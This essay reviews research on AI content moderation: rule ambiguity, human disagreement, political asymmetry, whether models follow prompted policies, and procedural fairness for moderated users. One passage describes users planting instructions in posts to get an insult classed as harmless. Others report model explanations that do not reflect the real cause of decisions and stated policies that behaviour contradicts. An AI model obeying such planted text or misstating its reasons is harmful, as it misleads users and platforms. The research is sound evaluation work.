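The remaining reply is to check the auditor against human judgment. O'Herlihy and Català asked 121 people to rate how defensible the decisions were in 30 cases. The rank correlation between their ratings and the auditor's was 0.66, where 1 would mean that people and the auditor put the cases in the same order. This is evidence that the auditor tracks something people recognise. But with 30 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.8, and more raters would do little to narrow it. A rank correlation also doesn't show whether people and the auditor agree on which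 decisions are indefensible, since people could order the cases just as the auditor did and still consider twice as many of them indefensible.

The auditor isn't very consistent on hard cases either. O'Herlihy and Català picked 100 contested decisions, half of them because the auditor had already given inconsistent verdicts on them, and ran the auditor 1,000 times on each at a low temperature. For 44 of the 100, it rated the decision indefensible in more than 10% but fewer than 90% of the runs. They attribute most of this to ambiguity in the rules rather than random sampling, since the difference between the inconsistent and the stable cases hardly shrank at higher temperatures. Even so, a single audit of a contested post is not very reliable, and the indices are more trustworthy as averages over many decisions.

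### How often do human moderators disagree?

Human moderators also disagree with each other, so agreement with them is an imperfect standard. *The Gray Area* analysed 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content in 24 Reddit communities over five years. Disputed cases, in which at least two moderators took contradictory actions on the same content, accounted for 13.5% of all actions.

Much of this disagreement comes from people correcting software. In 87% of disputed cases, a bot acted first and a human last, usually to restore something the bot had removed. For example, one keyword filter took down a comment in which a self-described "europoor" talked about keeping on some body fat until spring. That dispute can be explained by the filter's mistake, without any disagreement about what the rule meant.

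It's harder to tell how often humans disagree with one another. According to the paper, disputes involving only humans make up 54% of the actions in disputed cases, but humans acted both first and last in only 8% of the cases. Both figures could be right only if disputes between humans involved about 14 times as many actions per case as the others, which seems unlikely. Depending on which figure is closer to the truth, disagreement among humans affects between 1% and 7% of moderation actions.

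Both numbers probably understate how often two moderators would disagree if both judged every post independently, because the logs record a dispute only when a second moderator looked at the post and reversed the first one's decision. But the 24 communities chose to publish their logs and were mostly political or controversial, so they may have had more disputes than Reddit as a whole.

The subjects of the disputes fit Hart's distinction quite well. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones, while formatting violations were mostly undisputed. A limit on title length has almost no penumbra of unclear cases, but deciding whether someone is trolling requires guessing their intent.

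Language models also did worse where humans had disagreed. Llama 70B, the best of the six, had an average F1 across removals and approvals of 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and about 0.51 on disputes between humans. The sample contained equal numbers of removals and approvals, so flipping a coin would score about 0.5. However, the study treated the last moderator's action as correct, so a model that matched the first moderator's decision was marked wrong even if both decisions were defensible.

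### Does an open rule produce political bias?

An ambiguous rule lets a biased moderator treat similar posts differently without breaking the rule. Consider a mirrored pair of posts, one about Republicans and one about Democrats. If rule 4.2 would allow either decision on both posts, the moderator can remove the one about Republicans, leave up the one about Democrats, and cite the text accurately each time. If the rule clearly forbids both, the moderator can treat them differently only by disregarding it for one of them.

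As a rough calculation, suppose a moderator always follows the rules where they are clear, and the rules leave 18.2% of mirrored pairs open, the same as the ambiguity index with AskReddit's headings. If the moderator decided every open pair against the same side, the asymmetry would be 18.2 percentage points. With 7.4% of pairs open, the maximum would be 7.4 points. These are maximums, not estimates, and political posts may well be harder to settle than AskReddit questions.

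So a high ambiguity index isn't evidence of bias, and neither index can detect bias. A moderator that always removes the school board post about Republicans and never removes the matching post about Democrats would still have a defensibility index of 100% on the pair, because both decisions are defensible.

Entropy also fails to detect unequal treatment of mirrored posts. If 9 of 12 interpreters would remove one post and only 3 would remove its mirror, both posts have an entropy of 0.81. If all 12 would remove the first and none the second, both have an entropy of zero, and the rule looks clear. A platform that rewrote its rules only to reduce entropy could end up with wording that every interpreter applies with the same bias.

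The direct test would be to run mirrored pairs of posts under a short and a detailed version of the same rule and see whether the asymmetry shrinks. No published study appears to have done this with posts about opposing political sides. Palla and colleagues varied their policy descriptions from one-line drafts to comprehensive guidelines, but their texts weren't mirrored. Civelli and colleagues varied the model's political persona instead of the rule. The closest test is Wang and Song's, which swapped protected groups and found that adding a definition of hate speech did not close the gap in protection for women. This is a reason not to assume that more detail will remove an asymmetry, though the test covered only one definition and four models.

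In such a test, a detailed rule may lead a moderator to flag far fewer posts, as happened when other researchers gave models more detailed Bluesky policies. The asymmetry could then shrink simply because fewer posts were flagged. The tester should therefore report the flag rates, and should also include a third version padded with irrelevant text to separate the effect of detail from that of length. Detail can also introduce political bias. If every example of a banned comparison were an insult to Democrats, a model might learn that insults to Republicans are less serious.

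### Why a platform might want flexible rules

Platforms need not make their rules as unambiguous as possible. O'Herlihy and Català describe ambiguity as a deliberate feature of Reddit's rules, which state principles and leave moderators room to apply them to situations nobody foresaw. Very specific rules can create loopholes. If rule 4.2 listed rats, cockroaches and vermin, users could switch to maggots, and the platform would have to keep amending the list. O'Herlihy and Català propose restricting automated enforcement where the ambiguity index is high to preserve this flexibility.

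He and colleagues add a political reason. Legislators who disagree can sometimes pass a vague law because each expects their own reading to prevail. A platform's policy team might do the same with a rule on "dehumanising" speech that conservatives and progressives can both support until someone has to apply it. The disagreement then passes to the moderators, who have less authority to settle it.

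Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that moderation also has to leave room for new definitions and norms, and that the same words can mean different things in different communities. They worry that communities will reword their guidelines to suit the model, and that the rules will become whatever the model can apply. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, but the rewrite that required a song shows how it could happen.

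How well flexible rules work depends on who corrects bad readings. Courts have appeals and precedents, and American law limits how vague a criminal rule can be. He and colleagues mention a Cincinnati ordinance against "annoying" assemblies, which the Supreme Court found too vague in 1971. Volunteer moderators correct each other less formally. In the Reddit logs, moderators who reversed another human's decision had served an average of 51 days longer than the person they reversed. An AI moderator applies its own reading of a flexible rule to every post it judges. Unless someone reviews those decisions, that reading becomes the platform's policy even though nobody chose it.

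A platform can clarify a general rule without writing a legal code, however. AskReddit's short descriptions and examples removed most of the measured ambiguity while leaving the general rules in place. For rule 4.2, a platform could keep the general ban and add a sentence on whether it covers local officeholders whom a user attacks over their work. That would settle both the school board post and its mirror image, though moderators would still have to use their judgment on insults nobody has anticipated.

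## Do models follow the policy they are given?

An AI moderator can make correct decisions without following the policy it is given. Most platforms ban threats and racial slurs, and language models learn in training that people consider such posts harmful. When the policy agrees with what the model learned in training, a correct decision doesn't show which of the two the model relied on. Putting the rules in the prompt gives the platform control only if the model bases its decisions on those rules.

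### Two policies that demand opposite decisions

The cleanest test gives the moderator the same post under two clear policies, one that bans it and one that allows it. For example, one version of Rule 4.2 could protect political affiliation and another could explicitly exclude it. "Democrats are cockroaches" would break only the first version. A moderator that ignores the policy makes the same decision both times, so its accuracy is 50%. That could be mistaken for partial compliance, but the moderator gets no post right under both policies. A moderator that tossed a coin for each decision would get 25% of posts right under both.

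Adding the mirrored post, "Republicans are cockroaches", gives four decisions, one for each post under each version of the policy. A moderator that follows the policy removes both posts under the first version and neither under the second. Suppose a model instead removes the post about Democrats under both versions, but the post about Republicans only under the first. An audit that used only the first version would miss this lean, because the model removes both posts there, as the policy requires. No published study appears to have tested all four combinations.

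*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied the two-policy test to images. A policy for medical education might allow a nude photograph that a policy for a family site blocks. Each of the 2,000 prompts contained seven policies, on subjects such as nudity, violence and privacy, and the model had to block the image if it broke any of them. The researchers then looked at pairs of prompts with the same image but different correct answers.

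| Model | Accuracy | Pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1% |

The researchers trained the last model themselves for this task. The others did much worse on pairs than their accuracy suggests, and Llama Guard 4 hardly adapted to the policy. Some failures may come from misreading the image rather than ignoring the policy, a problem that wouldn't arise with text posts. Getting both answers in a pair right is also a demanding standard. People who took the test were right about 89% of the time, so if their errors were independent, they would get both answers right in about 79% of pairs.

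Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, ran a similar test on text with two small, older models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models first judged 500 posts from a hate speech dataset without a policy. They then judged them again under a permissive policy, which banned only explicit dehumanisation, and under a strict one, which banned all offensive language. Under the permissive policy, Llama reversed 51% of its removals and Mistral reversed 73%. Under the strict policy, Llama reversed 48% of its decisions to leave a post up and Mistral reversed 58%. In a separate test on medical claims, a strict policy led Llama to reverse only 10% of its decisions to leave a claim up.

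The researchers treat the unreversed decisions as resistance to the policy, but many were probably correct. The conflicts they count for the two policies always add up to 100% of the posts, so every removal must have counted as a conflict with the permissive policy, even removals of explicitly dehumanising posts, which that policy also banned. The problem is clearest in a further experiment, in which they trained Llama on examples labelled under the strict policy. Going by the published percentages, Llama then removed 27 of the 127 posts it had originally left up: 22 of the 28 that were hateful or offensive, and 5 of the 99 that were neither. That is close to what the policy required, but the researchers count it as a 21% success rate.

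The study shows that a prompt can change many decisions, but it can't show how often models fail to follow their policy. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) provides better evidence of such failures on text. It found that models often judged a text the same way under two criteria that called for different judgments.

### Training a model on contradictory policies

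If models apply their own standard of harm instead of the policy, one remedy is to train them on examples where that standard gives the wrong label. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) did this with a 9-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Each training example consisted of a policy, a text and a label. The same text appeared with opposite labels under different policies, so the model couldn't learn one fixed label for it.

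The researchers started with a moderate policy in each of seven areas, including hate speech and harassment, and wrote four variations on each, from very permissive to very strict. In some areas they then made smaller changes, such as dropping one group from the list of protected groups, which gave those areas 15 to 25 policies each. Whether rule 4.2 protects political affiliation is a similarly small difference.

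On policies and texts held back from training, CoPE had an F1 of 91% for hate speech, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024. CoPE's worst result was 73% for harassment, the area closest to political insults. GPT-4o scored 30% there because it caught 17% of the violations, although all its flags were correct.

These comparisons favour CoPE somewhat because the same process supplied both the training and the test data. A labelling tool built on GPT-4 produced most of the labels, and people corrected some of them. CoPE could therefore have learned the tool's labelling patterns as well as how to read a policy. On an outside hate speech benchmark, the two models tied at 84%. The published results give one score per area and do not show how often CoPE labelled the same text correctly under two opposing policies.

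Song and colleagues provide good evidence, from images, that developers can train a model to follow policies. They trained their model on pairs in which the same image was banned under one policy and allowed under another, and penalized it whenever its score for blocking the image wasn't sufficiently higher under the policy that banned it. The share of pairs with both answers right rose from 4.8% for the original model to 72.1%, and it was 70.4% on policies that weren't in the training data. Using the additional examples without this penalty made the model worse than it had been before that stage of training. Whether the method works equally well for political insults is an open question.

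Contradictory training needs policies with clear answers, so Chakrabarti and colleagues also developed a way to find unclear wording. They wrote a policy and asked a language model to reword it as much as possible without changing its meaning. Their labelling tool then labelled the same texts under both wordings. People reviewed only the texts that got different labels, revised the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9.

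A platform could do the same with rule 4.2. If the decision on the school board post changed when "because of their political affiliation" became "on account of the party they support", the policy team would know which phrase to clarify. But agreement between wordings, like a low entropy score, doesn't rule out a political lean, so the platform would still need mirrored pairs.

### The same rules in a different format

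Rewording or reformatting a policy can affect a model's accuracy, even when no human reader would consider the change important. In the playlist experiment described earlier, Palla and colleagues rewrote their policy in several styles while keeping nearly the same information. GPT-4o-mini was most accurate with bullet points and sections and least accurate with a wordy version. Accuracy also differed between plain text and the same policy in a structured data format (XML, YAML or JSON).

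Two of the prompt styles, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, had average accuracies of 78.90% and 78.97%, a difference well within chance. But the two prompts led to different decisions on some of the same requests. The researchers don't report how many decisions changed between repeated runs of one prompt, so some of these disagreements may be random.

When Palla and colleagues added facts and examples to the policy, accuracy rose on average, though the amount varied by category. The wordy version did poorly, so longer text seems to help when it adds information and to hurt when it only adds words.

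The order of the rules can also affect a model's verdicts. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested models that check conversations with AI systems against a list of rules, a task close to moderation. When they shuffled the list, the accuracy of DynaGuard-8B, a model specialised for such lists, fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, kept about the same accuracy when it reasoned before answering, but its verdicts stayed the same in only 89% of cases. An auditor testing whether a new rule changed enforcement should therefore also test the old rules in a new order, to measure how much change comes from the order alone.

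### When the policy adds a definition

Reclaimed slurs are a hard case because a model may fail to recognise one even when the policy clearly allows them. A community reclaims a slur when its members use the word among themselves to express pride or friendship. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Christina Chance and Kai-Wei Chang tested eight systems on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs against Black people, gay people and women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory.

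Four of the systems were general-purpose models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a model trained on WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The other four were built for moderation: OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. These are older models, mostly from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

The researchers measured agreement between each system and the annotators' majority with Cohen's kappa:

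κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Across all three slurs, the systems' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. The annotators considered about 59% of the posts reclaimed. A system that labeled the same share as reclaimed, but chose the posts at random, would agree with them about 52% of the time (0.59² + 0.41²). If a system used the two labels in the annotators' proportions, the observed range of kappas would correspond to agreement on between 47% and 66% of posts.

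Agreement was highest on the slur against women and lowest on the slur against Black people, where nearly every kappa was negative. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. As a group, general-purpose models did no better or worse than the systems built for moderation.

Part of this disagreement comes from the set-up. The annotators assumed that the post's author belonged to the community, but the basic prompt didn't tell the models to assume this. A model that treated the author as an outsider could reasonably label the same words derogatory. Platforms have this problem too, since they often don't know who the author is.

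A second prompt supplied both the missing assumption and definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. The models' explanations changed a lot, repeating terms from the definitions such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", and using the vocabulary of reclamation even to explain why a use was derogatory. Their decisions changed less consistently. Those of GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's endpoint moved closer to the annotators', while those of Llama 3.1 and the WildChat model moved further away. The paper concludes that definitions change a model's justifications more than its decisions. That fits the results, though there is no common scale for comparing a change in vocabulary with a change in labels. An explanation in the policy's own words is therefore weak evidence that the model applied the policy.

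ShieldGemma produces a probability that a text violates the policy in its prompt. When the researchers added a sentence saying that reclaimed language isn't a violation, its F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. This is not evidence that ShieldGemma had learned to tell reclaimed uses from derogatory ones, because labelling every post as reclaimed would give an F1 of about 0.74 on these posts. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The larger fall for reclaimed uses suggests that the model partly applied the exception as intended. Mostly, though, it became more lenient, which raises the risk of leaving up real abuse.

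### Is the cited rule the reason for the decision?

An AI moderator can name the rule that a post broke, and users may assume that this rule caused the removal. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* divided Bluesky's policy into 177 rules and asked models to quote the parts of the policy that supported each decision. Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the rules, Qwen3.5 never cited 47.5%, and neither model cited 40.1%.

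This doesn't show that the models ignored half of the policy. Of the 177 rules, 88 set out general principles and protected kinds of expression, and a model may not need to cite these when a more specific rule applies. The researchers also counted citations only on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, most of which involved sexual or graphic images or self-harm. A rule about something else could go uncited because no post in the sample broke it.

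The variation in citations is better evidence of whether the models follow the policy. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 tended to cite the same rules when they made the same decision and different rules when they disagreed. For example, one post crudely insulted Christ and then the reader. Gemma 4 labelled it intolerance because it targeted Christian beliefs, while Qwen3.5 labelled it rude because of its language. However, the same pattern would appear if a model decided first and then picked a rule to fit.

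Removing the cited rule is a better test of whether that rule caused the verdict. Li and colleagues took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%. When the researchers deleted the whole list of rules, DynaGuard and both versions of Qwen classified almost everything as safe. DynaGuard seems to need some rules in the prompt before it will flag anything, but not necessarily the rule that the conversation broke. Some of the remaining rules may have covered the same conduct, which would make keeping the verdict reasonable.

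A platform could run the same check on removals under rule 4.2. If deleting the rule usually restored posts attacking one party but not posts attacking the other, the rule would be the real reason for removal only for the first group of posts.

Evidence from a related task, chatbots' refusal of harmful requests, suggests that asking a model what its rules are is no substitute for testing its behaviour. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) compared four models' descriptions of their policies in 45 categories of harm with 47,496 responses to test requests. DeepSeek-V3.1's stated policy was to refuse all requests for religious proselytising, but it complied with the ones it received. On a scale from 0 to 1, consistency between stated rules and behaviour ranged from 0.245 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.800 for OpenAI's o4-mini. The score for o4-mini excludes the 29% of categories in which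 it gave no clear policy.

Most of the requests were reworded versions of 450 harmful prompts. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the originals but only 23% of the reworded versions. The study used DeepSeek-V3.1 to classify all four models' stated rules, including its own, so small differences between models should be given little weight. Still, a moderator's claim that it treats both parties equally would be poor evidence that it does.

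### Are newer models better at reading policies?

Developers now train models to apply whatever policy a customer supplies. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that reason through a written policy before labelling a text. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which each text came with several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if the model gave the right label under all of them. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b succeeded on 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the model OpenAI developed it from and 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5.

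The 46.3% success rate understates the model's accuracy on individual policies, because one wrong label out of several counts as complete failure. With ten policies and independent errors, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would also score 46.3%. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used, so the accuracy per policy is unknown. The gain over the original model is the more useful result, and it suggests that training for this task helps.

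OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its gpt-oss-safeguard models, and that the models are slow and expensive to run on every post. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for nuanced subjects, for risks with few labelled examples, and for cases where being able to explain a label matters more than speed. But the technical report warns that a model's reasoning can misstate the policy it was given, so platforms shouldn't show that reasoning to users unchecked.

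Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) report that Shieldstral, their 3-billion-parameter model, can match or outperform much larger models that have a fixed list of harms. In the Bluesky study, however, Shieldstral flagged 34% of randomly chosen posts when it had Bluesky's full policy in the prompt, although human annotators considered only 2.7% of them violations. A general-purpose Mistral model flagged about 10%. Llama Guard 4's F1 rose from 0.14 to 0.24 when it received Bluesky's policy instead of its own list of harms, but the general-purpose Llama 4 scored 0.44.

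*AdaGuard* (2026) shows a similar gap between tests. Its 4-billion-parameter model was right 89.3% of the time on one benchmark of user-defined policies and 71.8% on another. The model judges the behaviour of AI agents rather than users' posts, but the gap is a reason to test any such model on a platform's own rules before relying on its advertised accuracy.

The strongest evidence that models can apply a real policy comes from general-purpose models. On the random Bluesky posts, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's moderation system at the time. The sample contained only about 27 violations, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the gap is large. Detailed rules also reduced flagging by roughly half, as noted earlier, which shows that the models didn't ignore the text. Each model made the same decision at every level of detail for 95–96%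 of posts, but most random posts are harmless under any version of the policy, so this doesn't necessarily mean the models disregarded the changes. A test with opposing policies would show more, but the study didn't include one.

### Does a policy in the prompt govern the model?

Neumann and colleagues argue that better models won't solve the underlying problem, because putting rules in a prompt can't guarantee that a model will follow them. The company that made the model may have added its own instructions, which the model is supposed to prioritize over the platform's policy. Those instructions may therefore override even a platform rule that looks firm.

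A platform can avoid some of this by running an openly available model on its own computers, where no supplier can add a hidden prompt. It would still have to deal with the tendencies the model learned in training.

Users can also put instructions in their posts. For example, someone might write an insult and tell the moderator to classify it as harmless. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make its models produce a phrase that a higher-priority instruction prohibited. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted in 73% of tests, compared with 78% for the model it was built from. The smaller one resisted in 51%, compared with 64% for its original model. OpenAI considers this resistance less important for models that people don't chat with directly. That view seems too relaxed for moderation, where the model has to read text from people who may want to mislead it.

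Neumann and colleagues conclude that platforms need to test how prompts affect decisions and give users ways to contest them. They add that models should only assist human decisions, because a model can't take responsibility for what it does. The evidence on formatting and deleted rules supports the first recommendation well. The second needs a further argument, since the platform can take responsibility for an automated decision, as it already does when a keyword filter removes a post. Human moderators don't follow written rules perfectly either, so the lack of a guarantee that models will follow them doesn't by itself show that a person should make every decision.

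## Why does a fair procedure matter to the people being moderated?

When an AI moderator removes a post, the author can't check whether the model followed the policy in its prompt. The author sees only a notice, perhaps with a reason and a way to appeal. Research on procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how an authority reaches a decision, suggests that these details affect whether people accept decisions that go against them. The research began with courts and police, and there is much less evidence from platforms.

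### What makes a procedure seem fair?

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker started the field in the 1970s by studying how people prefer to settle disputes. They distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, which is the chance to present evidence and arguments. In their laboratory experiments, people generally preferred trials where each side presented its own case over trials where an investigator gathered the evidence, even though a third party decided the outcome in both. Thibaut and Walker thought people valued control over the process mainly because it helped them get a fair result.

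The person who wrote the school board post would have this kind of control if they could explain, before the moderator decided, that "rats" was a complaint about the budget. If the platform removes the post first, they can explain only in an appeal.

In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules that people use to judge whether a procedure is fair. It should treat people consistently, suppress the decision-maker's bias, use accurate information, provide a way to correct mistakes, represent the concerns of the people it affects and meet ordinary ethical standards. A mirrored-pair audit tests only some of these rules. A moderator that treats both parties identically but allows no appeals would still fail the rule on correcting mistakes.

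Tom Tyler, a psychologist at Yale Law School, argues that fair treatment by an authority matters because it shows people that they belong to a group and have standing in it. This would explain why people value being heard even when it can't change the result. *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* (Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues, 2022) lists his four criteria for fair treatment: voice (the chance to give one's side), neutrality (consistent and impartial application of the rules), respect, and trustworthy motives (the authority seems to care about people's needs).

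Procedural justice theory may not apply to platforms, because people care less about how strangers treat them and a user may not feel any shared membership with a large company. Katsaros and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a private platform may lack the authority courts have as part of the state.

### How is this different from deterrence?

Tyler's theory proposes that fair treatment leads people to see an authority as legitimate, which in turn leads them to follow its rules voluntarily. Under deterrence, people follow rules because they expect to be punished for breaking them, so the chance of getting caught and the severity of the penalty matter most.

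Deterrence theory and Tyler's theory differ most when users can break a rule without being caught. If a user knows that the moderator misses insults written in a new slang, deterrence theory predicts that they will switch to that slang. Tyler's theory predicts that they will be less likely to switch if they accept the platform's right to ban such insults.

Katsaros and colleagues argue that platforms have mostly relied on deterrence through removals, suspensions and bans. Their survey of Twitter users who had broken a rule suggests one limit of this approach. About a third said they had posted the tweet because they thought it was appropriate, and only 1.6% said they had wanted to hurt someone. People probably under-report malice, but a threatened ban can't deter someone who doesn't realise they are breaking a rule. However, such a person may only need to know the rule, whether or not they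 see the platform as legitimate.

### The Twitter survey

Katsaros and colleagues invited Twitter users in mainly English-speaking countries to take a survey if Twitter had found in the previous 30 days that they had broken its rules on hateful conduct, abuse or self-harm. Twitter had told these users to delete the offending tweet before they could use their accounts again. Of the 186,405 people who saw the invitation, 10,487 (5.6%) started the survey and 6,385 finished it. The researchers linked the answers to Twitter's records of each person's violations in the six months before the survey and the 90 days after it. In those 90 days, 22% of respondents broke a rule again.

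Respondents used five-point scales to rate the overall fairness of the process, their agreement with the decision, and seven statements about how Twitter had treated them.

| Statement | Average agreement (1–5) | Correlation with overall fairness | Correlation with a later violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter treated me with respect | 2.51 | 0.64 | −0.09 |
| I understand why I had to remove the tweet | 2.57 | 0.61 | −0.06 |
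| Twitter considers my feedback on its rules | 2.02 | 0.58 | −0.08 |
| Twitter considered my point of view | 1.63 | 0.55 | −0.04 |
| Twitter clearly explained its decision | 2.53 | 0.52 | −0.06 |
| Twitter treats everyone the same | 1.87 | 0.49 | −0.07 |
| I had a chance to give my point of view | 1.88 | 0.42 | −0.03 |

The researchers then modelled how these judgments related to each other and to later violations. The combined statements had a standardised coefficient of 0.52 with overall fairness, compared with 0.35 for agreement with the decision. (A standardised coefficient is the change in one measure, in standard deviations, when another rises by one standard deviation.) The coefficient between overall fairness and later violations was only −0.05 in the paper's text and −0.07 in its diagram. The whole model explained 3% of the variation in who broke a rule again, and past violations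 predicted this better than fairness did.

In a separate regression in the paper, each additional point of average agreement with the seven statements was associated with a fall of 2.8 percentage points in the chance of another violation. That is a modest difference compared with the 22% who broke a rule again, but it could matter on a platform with millions of violations.

The correlation doesn't prove Tyler's chain, most obviously because the survey didn't measure perceived legitimacy, the middle link. There are also other possible explanations. A quarrelsome person may be more likely both to call the process unfair and to start another fight. Someone who plans to post the same thing again has a reason to reject the decision. The researchers controlled for past violations, which helps, but a count of them captures only part of someone's temperament or intentions.

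Unequal enforcement could also produce the correlation. Suppose Twitter enforced its rules more strictly against one group. Members of that group would be right to say that it didn't treat everyone the same, and Twitter would also catch more of their later violations. The survey would then link perceived unfairness to reoffending even if people's opinions of Twitter had no effect on their behaviour.

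The link may also be weaker or stronger among the 94% who didn't respond to the survey. The survey missed people who had left Twitter or lost their accounts, including some who may have felt most unfairly treated. Twitter funded much of the study, and two of the researchers were part-time advisers to the company.

A later survey on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, found no significant link between perceived fairness and later removals. *Psychology of Content Moderation*, a set of course notes on that study by Katsaros, Nobo and Tyler (2025), reports a standardised coefficient of −0.032 (p = 0.532). This implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.13 to 0.07, which includes the Twitter estimate, so the two surveys don't really conflict. People who felt fairly treated did visit Nextdoor slightly more often afterwards.

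### What happens when platforms change the notice?

Experiments can avoid many of these problems by randomly varying what people are told. They are also useful because many users learn very little about decisions against them. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Oversight Board member Michael McConnell describes "a constant drumbeat" of users who see no reason why Meta disabled their accounts. He recommends prompt notices that name the rule, the penalty and the options for appeal.

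In the most relevant experiment, Katsaros and colleagues report that Facebook users who received information about the platform's rules in the week after a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the Twitter survey, but the information could have worked by teaching people the rules rather than by making Facebook seem more legitimate.

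Other field experiments have the same ambiguity. *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (Grüning and Kamin, 2025) reviews several. On Reddit's science community, a pinned reminder of the rules increased both compliance and new users' willingness to post. On Nextdoor, Kim, McDonald and colleagues randomised whether people joining a new group saw its guidelines (*Promoting Online Civility Through Platform Architecture*), and Grüning and Kamin report that the guidelines reduced the number of comments reported for abuse. They also note that the Reddit and Facebook researchers caution that reminders may work only if they make the consequences of breaking a rule clear. If so, deterrence may account for part of the effect.

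Grüning and Kamin suggest that removing posts may improve behaviour only when the platform also gives the author a reason or a way to appeal. They cite two Nextdoor trials in which hiding offensive comments without telling anyone had no significant effect on behaviour. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two such trials, with 200,000 users in total. In one, the filter cut views of offensive comments by only 12%, probably because it acted only after someone reported a comment. The trial compared people with and without the filter and did not test removal with a notice, so it is weak support for the idea that notices make the difference.

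Observational research on Reddit suggests that the content of an explanation matters too. Grüning and Kamin cite a study of millions of posts in which users who received an explanation were less likely to have another post removed, especially if the explanation was longer. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11.8 million moderation events and found that more elaborate explanations were associated with less repeat rule-breaking after routine violations, but could backfire after serious ones. Moderators didn't choose their wording at random, so these differences may partly reflect which users and posts received each type of explanation.

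Zhou and colleagues also counted users as compliant if they didn't sharply reduce their posting and weren't moderated unusually often afterward. This measure can't distinguish users who accept the rules from users who have learned to avoid detection, which is the most important difference between legitimacy and deterrence.

An AI moderator could easily write a detailed explanation for every removal. But a model's stated reason isn't necessarily what caused its decision, as the tests with deleted rules showed. A polite, plausible but wrong explanation might make users feel fairly treated while hiding the mistake they would need to point out in an appeal.

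### Do people call a procedure fair because they like the result?

A sceptic could say that people's sense of procedural justice mostly reflects outcome favourability, which is how far a decision gives them the result they wanted. If that were all it reflected, better notices and appeals would do little to make moderation seem fairer to people whose posts stayed down.

The original legal research gives this objection some support. In a 1974 experiment by Walker, Thibaut and two colleagues, students played a business game and then faced a trial for spying on their competitors. The verdict affected how satisfied they were. But whether they won or lost, students were more satisfied when each side presented its own case than when an investigator led the trial. Tyler later interviewed defendants in traffic and misdemeanour cases and found that their views of the procedure predicted their opinion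 of the court even after he controlled for the outcome.

Interviews can't fully settle whether people value a fair procedure apart from its outcome, because a defendant who expected a harsher sentence might see a modest fine as a good outcome. A 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley provides stronger evidence. The experimenters set students a work goal and let some give their opinion before the decision, some only afterwards and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke only afterwards still rated it fairer than those who had no say did. Speaking after the decision couldn't have improved the result, so these students must have valued being heard for some other reason.

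This shows that procedure has an effect of its own, but a work goal is a low-stakes matter, and the effect may not be large enough to calm a political dispute. The psychologist Linda Skitka and others later found that a fair procedure does much less to help people accept a result that violates their strong moral convictions. Many removed political posts probably involve such convictions.

The Twitter survey partly avoids the problem, because every respondent had received the same unwelcome instruction to delete a tweet. Their judgments of fairness still varied, and depended more on how Twitter had treated them than on whether they agreed with the instruction. But someone who agrees with a removal will find it easier to say they understand the reason, so the survey can't completely separate the effect of treatment from that of agreement. On Nextdoor, according to the course notes, people seemed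 to care as much about a fair outcome as about a fair process.

### Fairness for people who report posts

Moderation also affects people who report posts, and users whose content is removed are often reporters too. In the Nextdoor survey, 64% of users with removed content had also reported someone else's.

*Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (Shim and Jhaver, 2024) describes an experiment in which 2,936 Americans chose one of seven rule-breaking posts and reported it through one of 54 versions of a reporting form. The versions differed in their menus of violations, the guidelines they showed, the information they gave about the reviewer and whether they had a text box. Participants then rated the process from 1 to 7. They never learned the result of their report, so whether it went their way couldn't have affected their ratings.

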